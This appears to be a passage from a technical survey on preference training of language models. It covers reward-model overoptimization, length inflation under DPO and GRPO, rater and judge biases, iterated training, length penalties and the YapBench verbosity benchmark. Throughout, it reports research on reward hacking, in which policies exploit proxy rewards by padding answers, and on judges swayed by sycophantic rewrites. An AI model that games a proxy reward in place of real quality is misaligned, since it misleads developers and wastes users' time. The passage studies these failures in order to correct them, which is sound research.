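Imitation pulled the model towards the number of sections in the examples. DPO pushed it from 5.9 sections to 81.1, although no training answer had more than three, and in one printed example nearly every word was a bold heading. Reversing the preference made the model write fewer sections than either answer in the pair. If readers had wanted seven sections, a preference for three over two would have moved the model in the right direction, but 74 sections too far.

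An increase this large is probably not typical. The preferred answer had more sections in every pair, so no conflicting labels limited the slope. Geng and colleagues also chose the training settings by validation results, and because they defined quality as the number of sections, this presumably favoured settings that produced more sections. The experiment covers one small model and a feature that is very easy to produce. But it isolates the trait, and the pairs with equal numbers of sections rule out the possibility that DPO adds headings whatever the data.

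Developers have adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines delta-learning pairs with pairs labeled by a GPT model and reports that the two kinds give complementary gains. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs from the same project, in which the preferred response always comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

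When all the preference pairs come from the same two models, the answers differ in style as well as quality, and DPO can learn either difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a style feature predicts which answer is labeled better. If the larger model uses the feature in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q, someone who sees only that feature can guess the label correctly with probability ½ + ½|p − q|. For example, if the larger model uses bullet points 70% of the time and the smaller one 40%, someone who sees only whether an answer has bullet points can identify the "better" answer 65% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure.

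Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on data from several such model pairs, one pair at a time. Its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points, whereas training on the original data, which drew on many models and used a model as judge, raised it by 4.80 points. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that a single pair of small models can match a standard dataset. The two teams used different generators, prompts and starting models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Curci and colleagues also found that adding more generators, still without a judge, made up part of the shortfall for most of the models they tested.

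### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured quality rising and then falling during training well before this, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

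They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gold score followed

d(a − bd),

where a and b are fitted constants. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d) fitted better.

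The normal model with a straight-line reward gives the first of these formulas exactly. Moving the mean by δ costs a KL divergence of δ²/2s², so d = δ/(s√2), and the gain in average quality is

d(a − bd), with a = 2√2·ks(t* − μ) and b = 2ks².

In the running example this is 0.71d − 0.5d². It peaks at d = 0.71, when answers average 200 words, and returns to zero at d = 1.41, when they average 250 words.

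The match doesn't prove that a trait like length caused the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the gold score covers everything about an answer and other errors could produce a similar curve. But the experiments do rule out the simplest alternative, that the reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. With that kind of noise, true quality would keep rising as the policy was optimized, only more slowly than the reward. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to reward models that are wrong outside their training data, and give the example of a model that has learned that longer is always better. They also report that in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

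In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump without a reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. A quadratic in d, which the normal model predicts, fitted about as well as Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula. IPO overshot less than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but didn't remove the hump, so length can't have been the only trait involved.

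A more recent method, PEPO, is designed to prevent the decline. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO splits the data into two or three parts, trains a separate DPO policy on each, and scores each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt. With PEPO, win rates rose and then levelled off. At its best point, a Llama model trained this way beat its starting version 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier methods with the same aim.

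PEPO should work best where the policies disagree, as they might about strange responses that only one part of the data favours. It would do much less to correct an error they share. Suppose three policies learn slopes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 from comparisons among short answers. For long answers, the slope of 0.9 gives the lowest score, but that score still rises with every word. At β = 0.1, the mean length is about 375 words instead of 400.

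### What early stopping can and cannot do

Stopping training early has much the same effect as raising β. Suppose there is no KL penalty, and each step multiplies the probability of every response by e^(ηr) and rescales. After n steps the policy is the reference model times e^(nηr), which is the ideal policy for β = 1/(nη). With η = 0.01 and the example's straight-line reward, answers grow by a quarter of a word per step, reaching 200 words after 200 steps and 400 words after 1,000.

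Real training algorithms are less regular, but Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as in this example. Adding a penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't change the score at any given KL, so the penalty was equivalent to stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

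For one trait with a known target, early stopping can therefore work well. A developer saves copies of the model during training, measures the trait in each and keeps the one closest to the target. The developer has to measure the trait itself, or the quality of the responses, because the training statistics don't show the overshoot. Lambert explains that overfitting shows up on held-out data, but an overoptimized model can keep improving on held-out data because they measure the same imperfect objective. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO's loss and its accuracy at ranking pairs both had little relation to win rate. Barla and colleagues found that the saved copy with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, and that higher losses often went with better win rates.

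The best stopping point also differs between projects. In the Reddit experiments, runs with a weak KL constraint mostly did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, whereas Barla and colleagues' models kept improving for several passes.

More data justify longer training only if the reward is wrong because data are scarce. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study that case in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treating the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand to a million comparisons doubles log M and raises the possible gain by about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter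 reward model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

The budget for a straight-line length reward doesn't grow with more comparisons, because extra comparisons of the same kind leave the line straight. In the example, answers reach the target at a KL of 0.5, however many comparisons there are. Using a budget of log 300,000 ≈ 12.6 entirely on length would produce answers of about 401 words.

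With the straight-line reward, even stopping training at exactly the right point leaves the spread of the trait unchanged. In the table above, this reward does best at β = 0.5, where answers average exactly 200 words but still vary in length as much as they did before training, and average quality is −0.25. The peaked reward reaches an average quality of −0.05 at β = 0.1, because it also makes very short and very long answers rarer.

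Developers usually choose a stopping point by overall performance. *Olmo 3* reports that training past the best point hurt benchmark results, so its developers tried different learning rates and amounts of data and kept the setting that did best on a development set. Lambert adds that the developers chose a checkpoint that was stronger at mathematics, code and reasoning over those that did best on chat benchmarks scored by a model.

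Choosing β to maximize overall quality mostly benefits the traits where a miss lowers quality the most. In the earlier example, if length and confidence each start one standard deviation below their targets, total quality is highest at β ≈ 0.485. At that point, length averages 202 words, almost exactly on target, while confidence has moved about a fifth of the way to its target.

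## Do fresh comparisons bring the trait back?

Fresh comparisons can correct an overshoot caused by extrapolating from old data, but not one caused by raters who like too much of the trait. Suppose raters have only compared answers of 50 to 150 words, and the fitted reward rises in a straight line with length, so it scores a 400-word answer above a 200-word one. If raters then see some 400-word answers and find them too long, the new labels correct this extrapolation error. If raters prefer the 400-word answers even though 200 words would have served readers better, the excess comes from rater bias, and the new labels reinforce it.

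A single round of training can push a trait past its level in the training data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO made answers longer, on average, than both the preferred and the rejected answers it was trained on. Many developers therefore train in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new pairs of responses, raters or a reward model judge them, and training continues on the judged pairs.

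### How the gap changes from round to round

In the running example, answers average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50, the target is 200 and k = 1. Suppose that in every round raters compare pairs from the current model, developers fit a new straight-line reward to those pairs alone, and the current model becomes the new reference model. The fitted slope is 2k(t* − μ), and training moves the mean by s²/β times the slope, so

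new gap = (1 − 2ks²/β) × old gap,

where the gap is t* − μ. Once answers are too long, the slope turns negative, so even a straight-line reward can correct an overshoot one round later. Here 2ks² = 0.5, and the result depends on β:

| β | Gap multiplied by | Mean length after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 175, 188, 194 | Steady approach |
| 0.5 | 0 | 200, 200, 200 | Exact landing |
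| 0.3 | −0.67 | 233, 178, 215 | Swings to and fro, closing in |
| 0.2 | −1.5 | 275, 88, 369 | Divergence |

At β = 0.25 the multiplier is −1, and the mean alternates between 250 and 150 words. At higher values of β, each miss is smaller than the last, and the mean settles at the target. At lower values the misses grow, and a fourth round at β = 0.2 would give a negative length, so the formula no longer applies by then.

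The formula assumes that all raters share one target, that quality falls with the square of the distance from it, and that each round of training reaches the ideal policy. It also assumes that lengths stay normally distributed with a constant variance, which is probably the least realistic assumption. If the standard deviation halves after every round, training at β = 1 stalls at about 179 words because the model's answers no longer vary enough in length for training to select from. If the standard deviation is instead always a third of the mean, the formula at β = 0.3 gives 233, 99, 172 and 233 words, and the lengths keep cycling.

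### What to keep between rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" reward model replaced human raters, and the policy trained against a much smaller reward model. In each round, the gold model labeled new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.

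Over the rounds, the small reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores, although gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimization remained. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence in runs that restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round.

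The best results came from combining this restart with a reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Continuing from the latest policy did worst. Policies trained that way overoptimized in the second round, their outputs became less varied, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies worked better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

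The length example suggests why pooling and restarting help. At β = 0.2, where the earlier procedure diverged, the mean length goes from 275 words to 119, 197 and 187, then settles at 186. Pooling in old comparisons makes the reward's slope change less each round, and restarting means each round begins from the 150-word model instead of the last overshoot. The answers stay slightly short because the reward must still slope upward to move the restarted model above 150 words. A more flexible reward model could do better, since the pooled pairs lie on both sides of the target and it could learn a reward that peaks between them.

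This is good evidence that fresh labels reduce extrapolation error, but it isn't evidence about rater bias, because the gold model served as both the rater and the measure of quality. Wolf and colleagues tracked overall scores, not length or any other single trait.

Developers can also choose which comparisons to collect. Formenti and colleagues train one language model to write a response and a second to write an alternative on which several preference models disagree. People can label those pairs first. Like PEPO, this method can miss an error that all the preference models share.

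### When raters reward too much

To include rater bias, we need separate targets for the amount that raters reward and the amount that serves readers. Suppose readers do best with 200 words but raters reward 260. At β = 1, the gap to the raters' target halves each round, so answers average 205 words after one round, 233 after two and 246 after three. The first round lands close to the readers' target by chance, and each later round makes the answers worse for readers, until the length levels off at 260 words, 60 more than they need.

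If raters always prefer the longer answer, the slope never changes sign and length never levels off. The same could happen if raters' standards change with what they see. Lambert notes that preferences can drift during labeling. If the raters' target stays 50 words above the current average, training at β = 0.5 adds 50 words every round.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tracked answer length over three rounds of DPO. The starting point was a 7-billion-parameter chat model whose answers averaged 1,376 characters on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges answers to 805 questions. The first round used existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. In each of the next two rounds, the latest model wrote new pairs of answers and served as the reference model, while a fixed reward model judged the pairs.

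Without a length penalty, answers reached about 5,600 characters by the third round, with no sign of levelling off. The model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Preview, but only 45.5% after a statistical correction for length. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it scored 18.1%, below the 22.1% from ordinary DPO. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty from the second round on, average lengths were 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 characters, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 29.4% to 50.5%. Length levelled off because of the penalty, not the fresh pairs.

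Liu and colleagues found that training on pairs of new responses brought significant gains in quality, whereas further passes through the first dataset did not.

Two other experiments found that training on a model's own responses made answers longer. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs written by other models with pairs written by the model in training, using the same reward model to rank both. The model's own pairs raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 16.4% to 25.2%, but lengthened its answers from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Further rounds made the length problem worse. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), where a model judges its own answers, turning off length control made responses longer and raised the raw win rate, but lowered the length-corrected win rate.

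Shen and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are too alike for a reward model to rank easily, and that DPO is then too sensitive to small differences. If two answers are about equally good, even a slight preference for length could decide which wins.

None of these three experiments shows whether human raters would have stopped the growth. Liu and Shen collected fresh responses, but a fixed reward model, not people, labeled every pair. That model might have learned a preference for length from its training data, or it might have been extrapolating to answers longer than any in that data. Retraining it on new human labels would fix the extrapolation but not the learned preference for length.

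### Does side-by-side judging exaggerate traits?

Raters usually see two answers side by side, while a reader sees only one. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) studied how this difference affects people's judgments of happiness. They asked 249 students to imagine having sold copies of their own poetry book and to rate their happiness from 1 to 9. Some students rated four sales figures together, and others saw only one of them.

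| Copies sold | Rated together | Rated alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 to 240 copies added 5.2 points among students who saw all four sales figures, but only 0.7 among those who each saw one. The difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies was smaller for students who saw all four figures, at 1.7 points compared with 5.0. A 2021 replication reproduced this experiment but had mixed results overall, according to the *Distinction Bias* page in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

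In another experiment, students had to write about either a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or a success while eating a 5-gram one. When choosing for others, 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. But students who were assigned one task were much happier with the success, which averaged 2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.71 for the failure. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference.

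The effect depends on how hard an attribute is to judge alone. When Hsee and Zhang replaced book sales with grades from A to D, which students know well, joint and separate ratings gave almost the same results. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe a test with two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. People offered more for the low-distortion player when they saw the two side by side ($228 against $204), but less when they saw them separately ($212 against $256). Telling people the usual range of distortion removed the reversal. Raters of chatbot answers might likewise judge length better if they knew what length suits the question.

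These experiments mostly concern attributes where more is always better or less is always better. For a trait with a target, exaggeration could have two effects. If raters only become more sensitive to distance from the target, k increases. The target stays at 200 words, but training takes larger steps and may overshoot it. If seeing the answers together also makes "more" look better, the target moves. Adding a bonus of ct to −k(t − t*)² shifts the peak by c/2k. With t in hundreds of words, k = 1 and c = 1, raters prefer 250 words instead of 200.

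Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for such a shift in language models used as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model make the losing answer more assertive, long-winded or sycophantic without changing its facts. Four judges compared the answers directly or scored each separately from 1 to 7. The table shows how often the rewrite reversed the original preference, averaged over the judges.

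| Rewrite | Direct comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More long-winded | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| More sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones overall. The rewrites labeled long-winded used dense, academic language, and those labeled sycophantic were mainly very polite and accommodating, so the experiment didn't isolate the effects of word count or agreement with false claims.

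In a second test, judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions. When two answers followed them equally well, separate scoring gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but direct comparison produced ties only 2% to 7% of the time. In direct comparisons, judges tended to favour the answer with the added trait, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Some of separate scoring's apparent resistance to the trait may be insensitivity, because a seven-point scale misses small differences.

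*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows a drawback of that lack of sensitivity. It tested separate scoring and direct comparison on 319 pairs in which the worse answer was written to look better, and on 1,131 ordinary pairs. On the deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 52% of the time with separate scores and 36% with direct comparison, while GPT-4o agreed 88% and 86% of the time. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o did much better with direct comparison, at 69% against 52%. Having the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on deceptive pairs to 54% without lowering it on ordinary ones.

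Evidence from human raters is less clear. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected separate ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers, and the two disagreed in 58% of 500 cases, counting ties. People tended to favor denser answers when rating answers separately but more accurate ones when comparing them, the opposite of what we would expect if comparison exaggerated style. The study found no length preference in the direct comparisons, but it capped answers at 128 tokens, so raters never saw a really long one.

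Direct comparison also makes raters more consistent with one another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. The experts also used the scale differently, with some giving extreme scores to 10% of items and others to 81%. But raters can agree and still be biased, for example if they all prefer long answers.

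### Testing both sides of the target

A developer can look for rater bias by showing raters pairs from both sides of the suspected target. The answers in each pair should have the same content and differ only in the trait. For a suspected target of 200 words, the developer might use one pair of 100 and 150 words and another of 250 and 300. With k = 1, the midpoint rule predicts how often raters choose the longer answer:

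| What raters reward | 150 words over 100 | 300 words over 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 68% | 32% |
| 260 words | 79% | 46% |
| Always more, at a constant rate | 68% | 68% |

In the last row, the rate is set so that the short pair gives the same result as a 200-word target. Testing only short answers would therefore not distinguish the two, however many raters took part. On the long pair, 100 independent comparisons would give a standard error of about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish 32% from 68%.

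The developer should then score the same pairs with the reward model. If raters prefer 250 words but the reward model scores 300-word answers higher, the model is extrapolating, and the developer should add these comparisons to its next training set. If raters also prefer 300 words, the developer still needs to find out whether the extra length helps readers, for example by giving each reader a single answer and measuring how well they understand or use it. If readers do better with 250 words, the developer needs to change the instructions or the raters before collecting more comparisons.

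## What has preference training done to response length?

Preference training has tended to make chatbots' answers longer, and much of the extra length has added little quality. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew steadily longer during RLHF and that length accounted for a large part of the measured gains, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). DPO can also lengthen answers, as the previous section noted.

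Language models that judge chatbots also favour long answers, which inflates the scores of wordy models. Dubois and colleagues (2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate to correct for this, as described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026). This method fits a regression to the judge's choices and then drops the length term. Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1, and the regression attributes 0.8 of that to A's longer answers. The remaining 0.2 gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%. The correction brings rankings closer to those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote. But it treats every effect of length as bias, and Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that long answers win mainly because they contain more information.

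### Training with and without a length penalty

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how much longer answers become when training does not limit their length. They trained two chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model.

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a model's answers with one another. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, eight in these chat experiments, and the reward model scores them. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage,

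(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A cap limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the objective, and the usual KL penalty also applies.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a slight preference for length. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four answers with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. If the second four are equally useful and their rewards differ only because of length, GRPO trains the model towards the longest as strongly as it would towards a much better answer.

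The table compares the original models with versions trained by plain GRPO and by GR³, a method from Li and colleagues that adds a length penalty. The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, whereas the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
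| | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of both models' answers on Arena-Hard. The smaller model's uncorrected Arena-Hard score rose by 19 points, while its length-controlled score fell by 6. With GR³, both models scored at least as well as with plain GRPO, and the larger one's answers stayed almost the same length as before training. The extra thousand tokens were therefore not needed for the gain in quality, at least as model judges measure it.

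GR³, short for group relative reward rescaling, multiplies each answer's reward R by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

At α = 0.33, the setting for mathematics, an average-length answer keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Because the factor multiplies the reward, good answers gain more from brevity than bad ones. Halving an average-length answer adds 0.096 to its reward if R is 0.9, but only 0.011 if R is 0.1. A penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token gives both answers the same gain, so a model can raise its reward by writing something short and useless. When Li and colleagues added a separate length term to the reward, quality dropped at every strength they tested.

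For chat they set α to only 0.00133, at which doubling an average answer's length lowers its reward by about 0.13%. This small penalty still halved the length of the answers, probably because R is a logistic function of how far an answer's score exceeds that of a reference answer, so it flattens out near 1. An answer that beats the reference by 6 points has R = 0.9975, and one that beats it by 7 has R = 0.9991. That extra point from the reward model adds only 0.0016 to R, hardly more than the penalty for doubling the length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies both.

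This would also fit the way answers first grew and then shrank during training. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the multiplication, which strengthens the penalty as rewards rise. The flattening of R would add to the effect once most answers beat the reference.

GR³ has no target length. It favours the shorter of two equally good answers, however short both already are. It measures length relative to the group's average, so halving the length of every answer leaves all the factors unchanged. Li and colleagues instead choose α so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. The 1,178 tokens resulted from 400 steps of training with the reward model's preferences and this penalty. A later section covers rewards with a stated length target.

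### Has the bias changed sign?

Some developers have tried to remove length bias from the reward model itself. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this goes too far, using four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a language model that predates today's chatbots.

For each question in a set of school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones: an ordinary answer and a version that a language model had padded with explanation and context. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the ordinary correct answers 171, and the padded ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

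| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer | Padded correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

On this test, the length bias has reversed. DeBERTa didn't reliably score correct answers above wrong ones when the two were about equally long, but it usually did once the correct answer was padded. The four newer models scored padded answers lower, often low enough to rank a correct answer below a wrong one. Fein and colleagues link this to the curated data that the newer models' developers used to remove a preference for verbosity. That is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of the same model with and without the curated data.

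The change doesn't extend to answers in general. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, all five models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards. The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. Those figures pool different prompts, some of which need long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the average correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa and between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models. Only the AllenAI model favoured shorter answers, and only slightly, with an average correlation of −0.06.

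A reward that peaks at a moderate length could explain both findings, since it would rise over ordinary lengths and fall for a 477-word solution to a school problem. But a reward model that rewards information and penalizes repetition could give the same results without representing length. Readers would probably prefer the unpadded solution too, so the reward model is clearly in error only when it scores a wrong answer above a long correct one.

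Even a weak correlation between reward and length can have a large effect on length during training. Li and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B, which has a correlation of 0.13, as the reward model when plain GRPO doubled the length of answers. In the straight-line model from an earlier section, training moves the mean length by s²w/β, where s is the standard deviation of length and w is the slope of reward against length. The slope equals ρσ/s, where ρ is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so the mean moves by ρσ/β standard deviations. Li and colleagues set β to 0.001. If σ is 0.1, a correlation of 0.13 moves the ideal policy's mean length by 13 standard deviations, though 400 training steps would not be enough to move it that far.

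Corrections can also fail if they pool all prompts. Fein and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' calibration method, which estimates the effect of length across the whole dataset. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation for the smallest Skywork model went from +0.09 to −0.23. GRPO and best-of-n sampling both compare answers to the same prompt, so the calibration overcorrected this model for use with those methods.

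Fein and colleagues' own correction changes the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. They find the average difference between the activations for padded and ordinary answers, then remove that component from the activations before the model computes its reward. This raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and lowered DeBERTa's to 46.6%, which suggests that DeBERTa's earlier success came entirely from length. With a version of the correction built from AlpacaEval answers, four of the five reward models selected better answers, as measured by length-controlled win rate, while the AllenAI model selected worse ones.

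### Fitting a curve to reward and length

A correction can also fail if it assumes that reward changes linearly with length. If reward peaks at a middle length, its linear correlation with length can be zero even though length strongly affects reward. Zhao and colleagues built a correction that can handle such curves. Their fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened.

A small network takes only an answer's length as input and is trained to output a number that correlates as closely as possible with the reward. The reward model then continues training on the original comparisons, with an added penalty for correlating with the small network's output. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so the small network can detect any remaining dependence on length.

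In the test data, raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The ordinary reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B matched their choice 81% of the time when they chose the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they chose the shorter one. These figures imply that the model scored the longer answer higher in about 65% of pairs. The figure for the Gemma2-9B version is about 69%. Both models therefore favored longer answers more often than the raters did. Even a well-fitted model can do this, because always picking the higher score turns a slight preference into a definite choice.

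After the correction, the two reward models preferred the longer answer in about 57% and 54% of pairs, and their overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues then used them to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. With the corrected labels, the Qwen model's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. When they instead subtracted a fixed amount of reward per token, Qwen's answers averaged 227 tokens and its win rate was 57.7%. With the corrected labels, the Gemma model's answers shrank from 267 tokens to 189, and its win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%.

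Zhao and colleagues question whether the right correlation between length and preference is zero. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and some explicitly ask for detail. If raters chose longer answers partly because those answers were more useful, making the reward independent of length discards some of their preference for useful answers. Such a reward also can't peak at the right length, so length depends on the other qualities that the reward model values.

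### How much do chatbots write when a short answer is enough?

The experiments described so far used models that researchers trained themselves. To test released chatbots, Borisov and colleagues built YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. It contains 60 unclear or nearly empty messages (such as "42" or a row of dots), 126 questions about simple facts, and 118 requests for a single line of code.

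Each prompt comes with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct and clear. A response's excess length is

max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer),

measured in characters. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the minimal answer is "0". A 147-character reply that also gives the temperature in Fahrenheit and discusses air pressure has an excess of 146. Borisov and colleagues take the median excess in each category and average the three medians.

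They tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning. They counted only the final answer, not the reasoning. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover today's leading systems. A selection shows how widely they vary:

| Model | Unclear message | Simple fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
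| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 252.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |

The results don't show a steady increase in excess length over time, although GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least verbose of the 76 models, is one of the oldest. Among the OpenAI models in the table, excess length peaked with GPT-4 Turbo and then fell. The GLM series went from the most verbose model in the test to the fourth least verbose in two version updates. Across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation and could easily be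 chance.

A single average also hides large differences between kinds of prompt. GPT-5 had the smallest excess of any model on simple facts but wrote hundreds of unneeded characters in reply to unclear messages, where a brief request for clarification would do. GPT-4o kept its replies to unclear messages fairly short but added long explanations around single lines of code. One overall penalty on length would be a poor fix for either model, because it would also shorten answers that are already about the right length.

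YapBench can't detect replies that are too short. A reply shorter than the minimal answer has an excess of zero, and Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether replies were correct, so a model that wrote a single character every time would get a perfect score. They plan to add prompts that call for detail as a control. The minimal answers are also open to dispute. Asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat, defines a desert. Borisov and colleagues count this as verbosity, but many readers would be puzzled by the answer without the explanation.

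The benchmark also doesn't isolate preference training as the cause. It compares finished products, whose developers changed many things at once, and it doesn't include versions of the same model from before and after preference training. The experiments by Li and colleagues are better evidence of cause and effect.

### A measured peak in reasoning length

The clearest evidence that a middle length is best comes from a different setting, in which models reason step by step before answering, and a program rather than raters checks the answer and determines the reward. Length affects whether the answer is right in this setting, so these results don't show how much text readers like.

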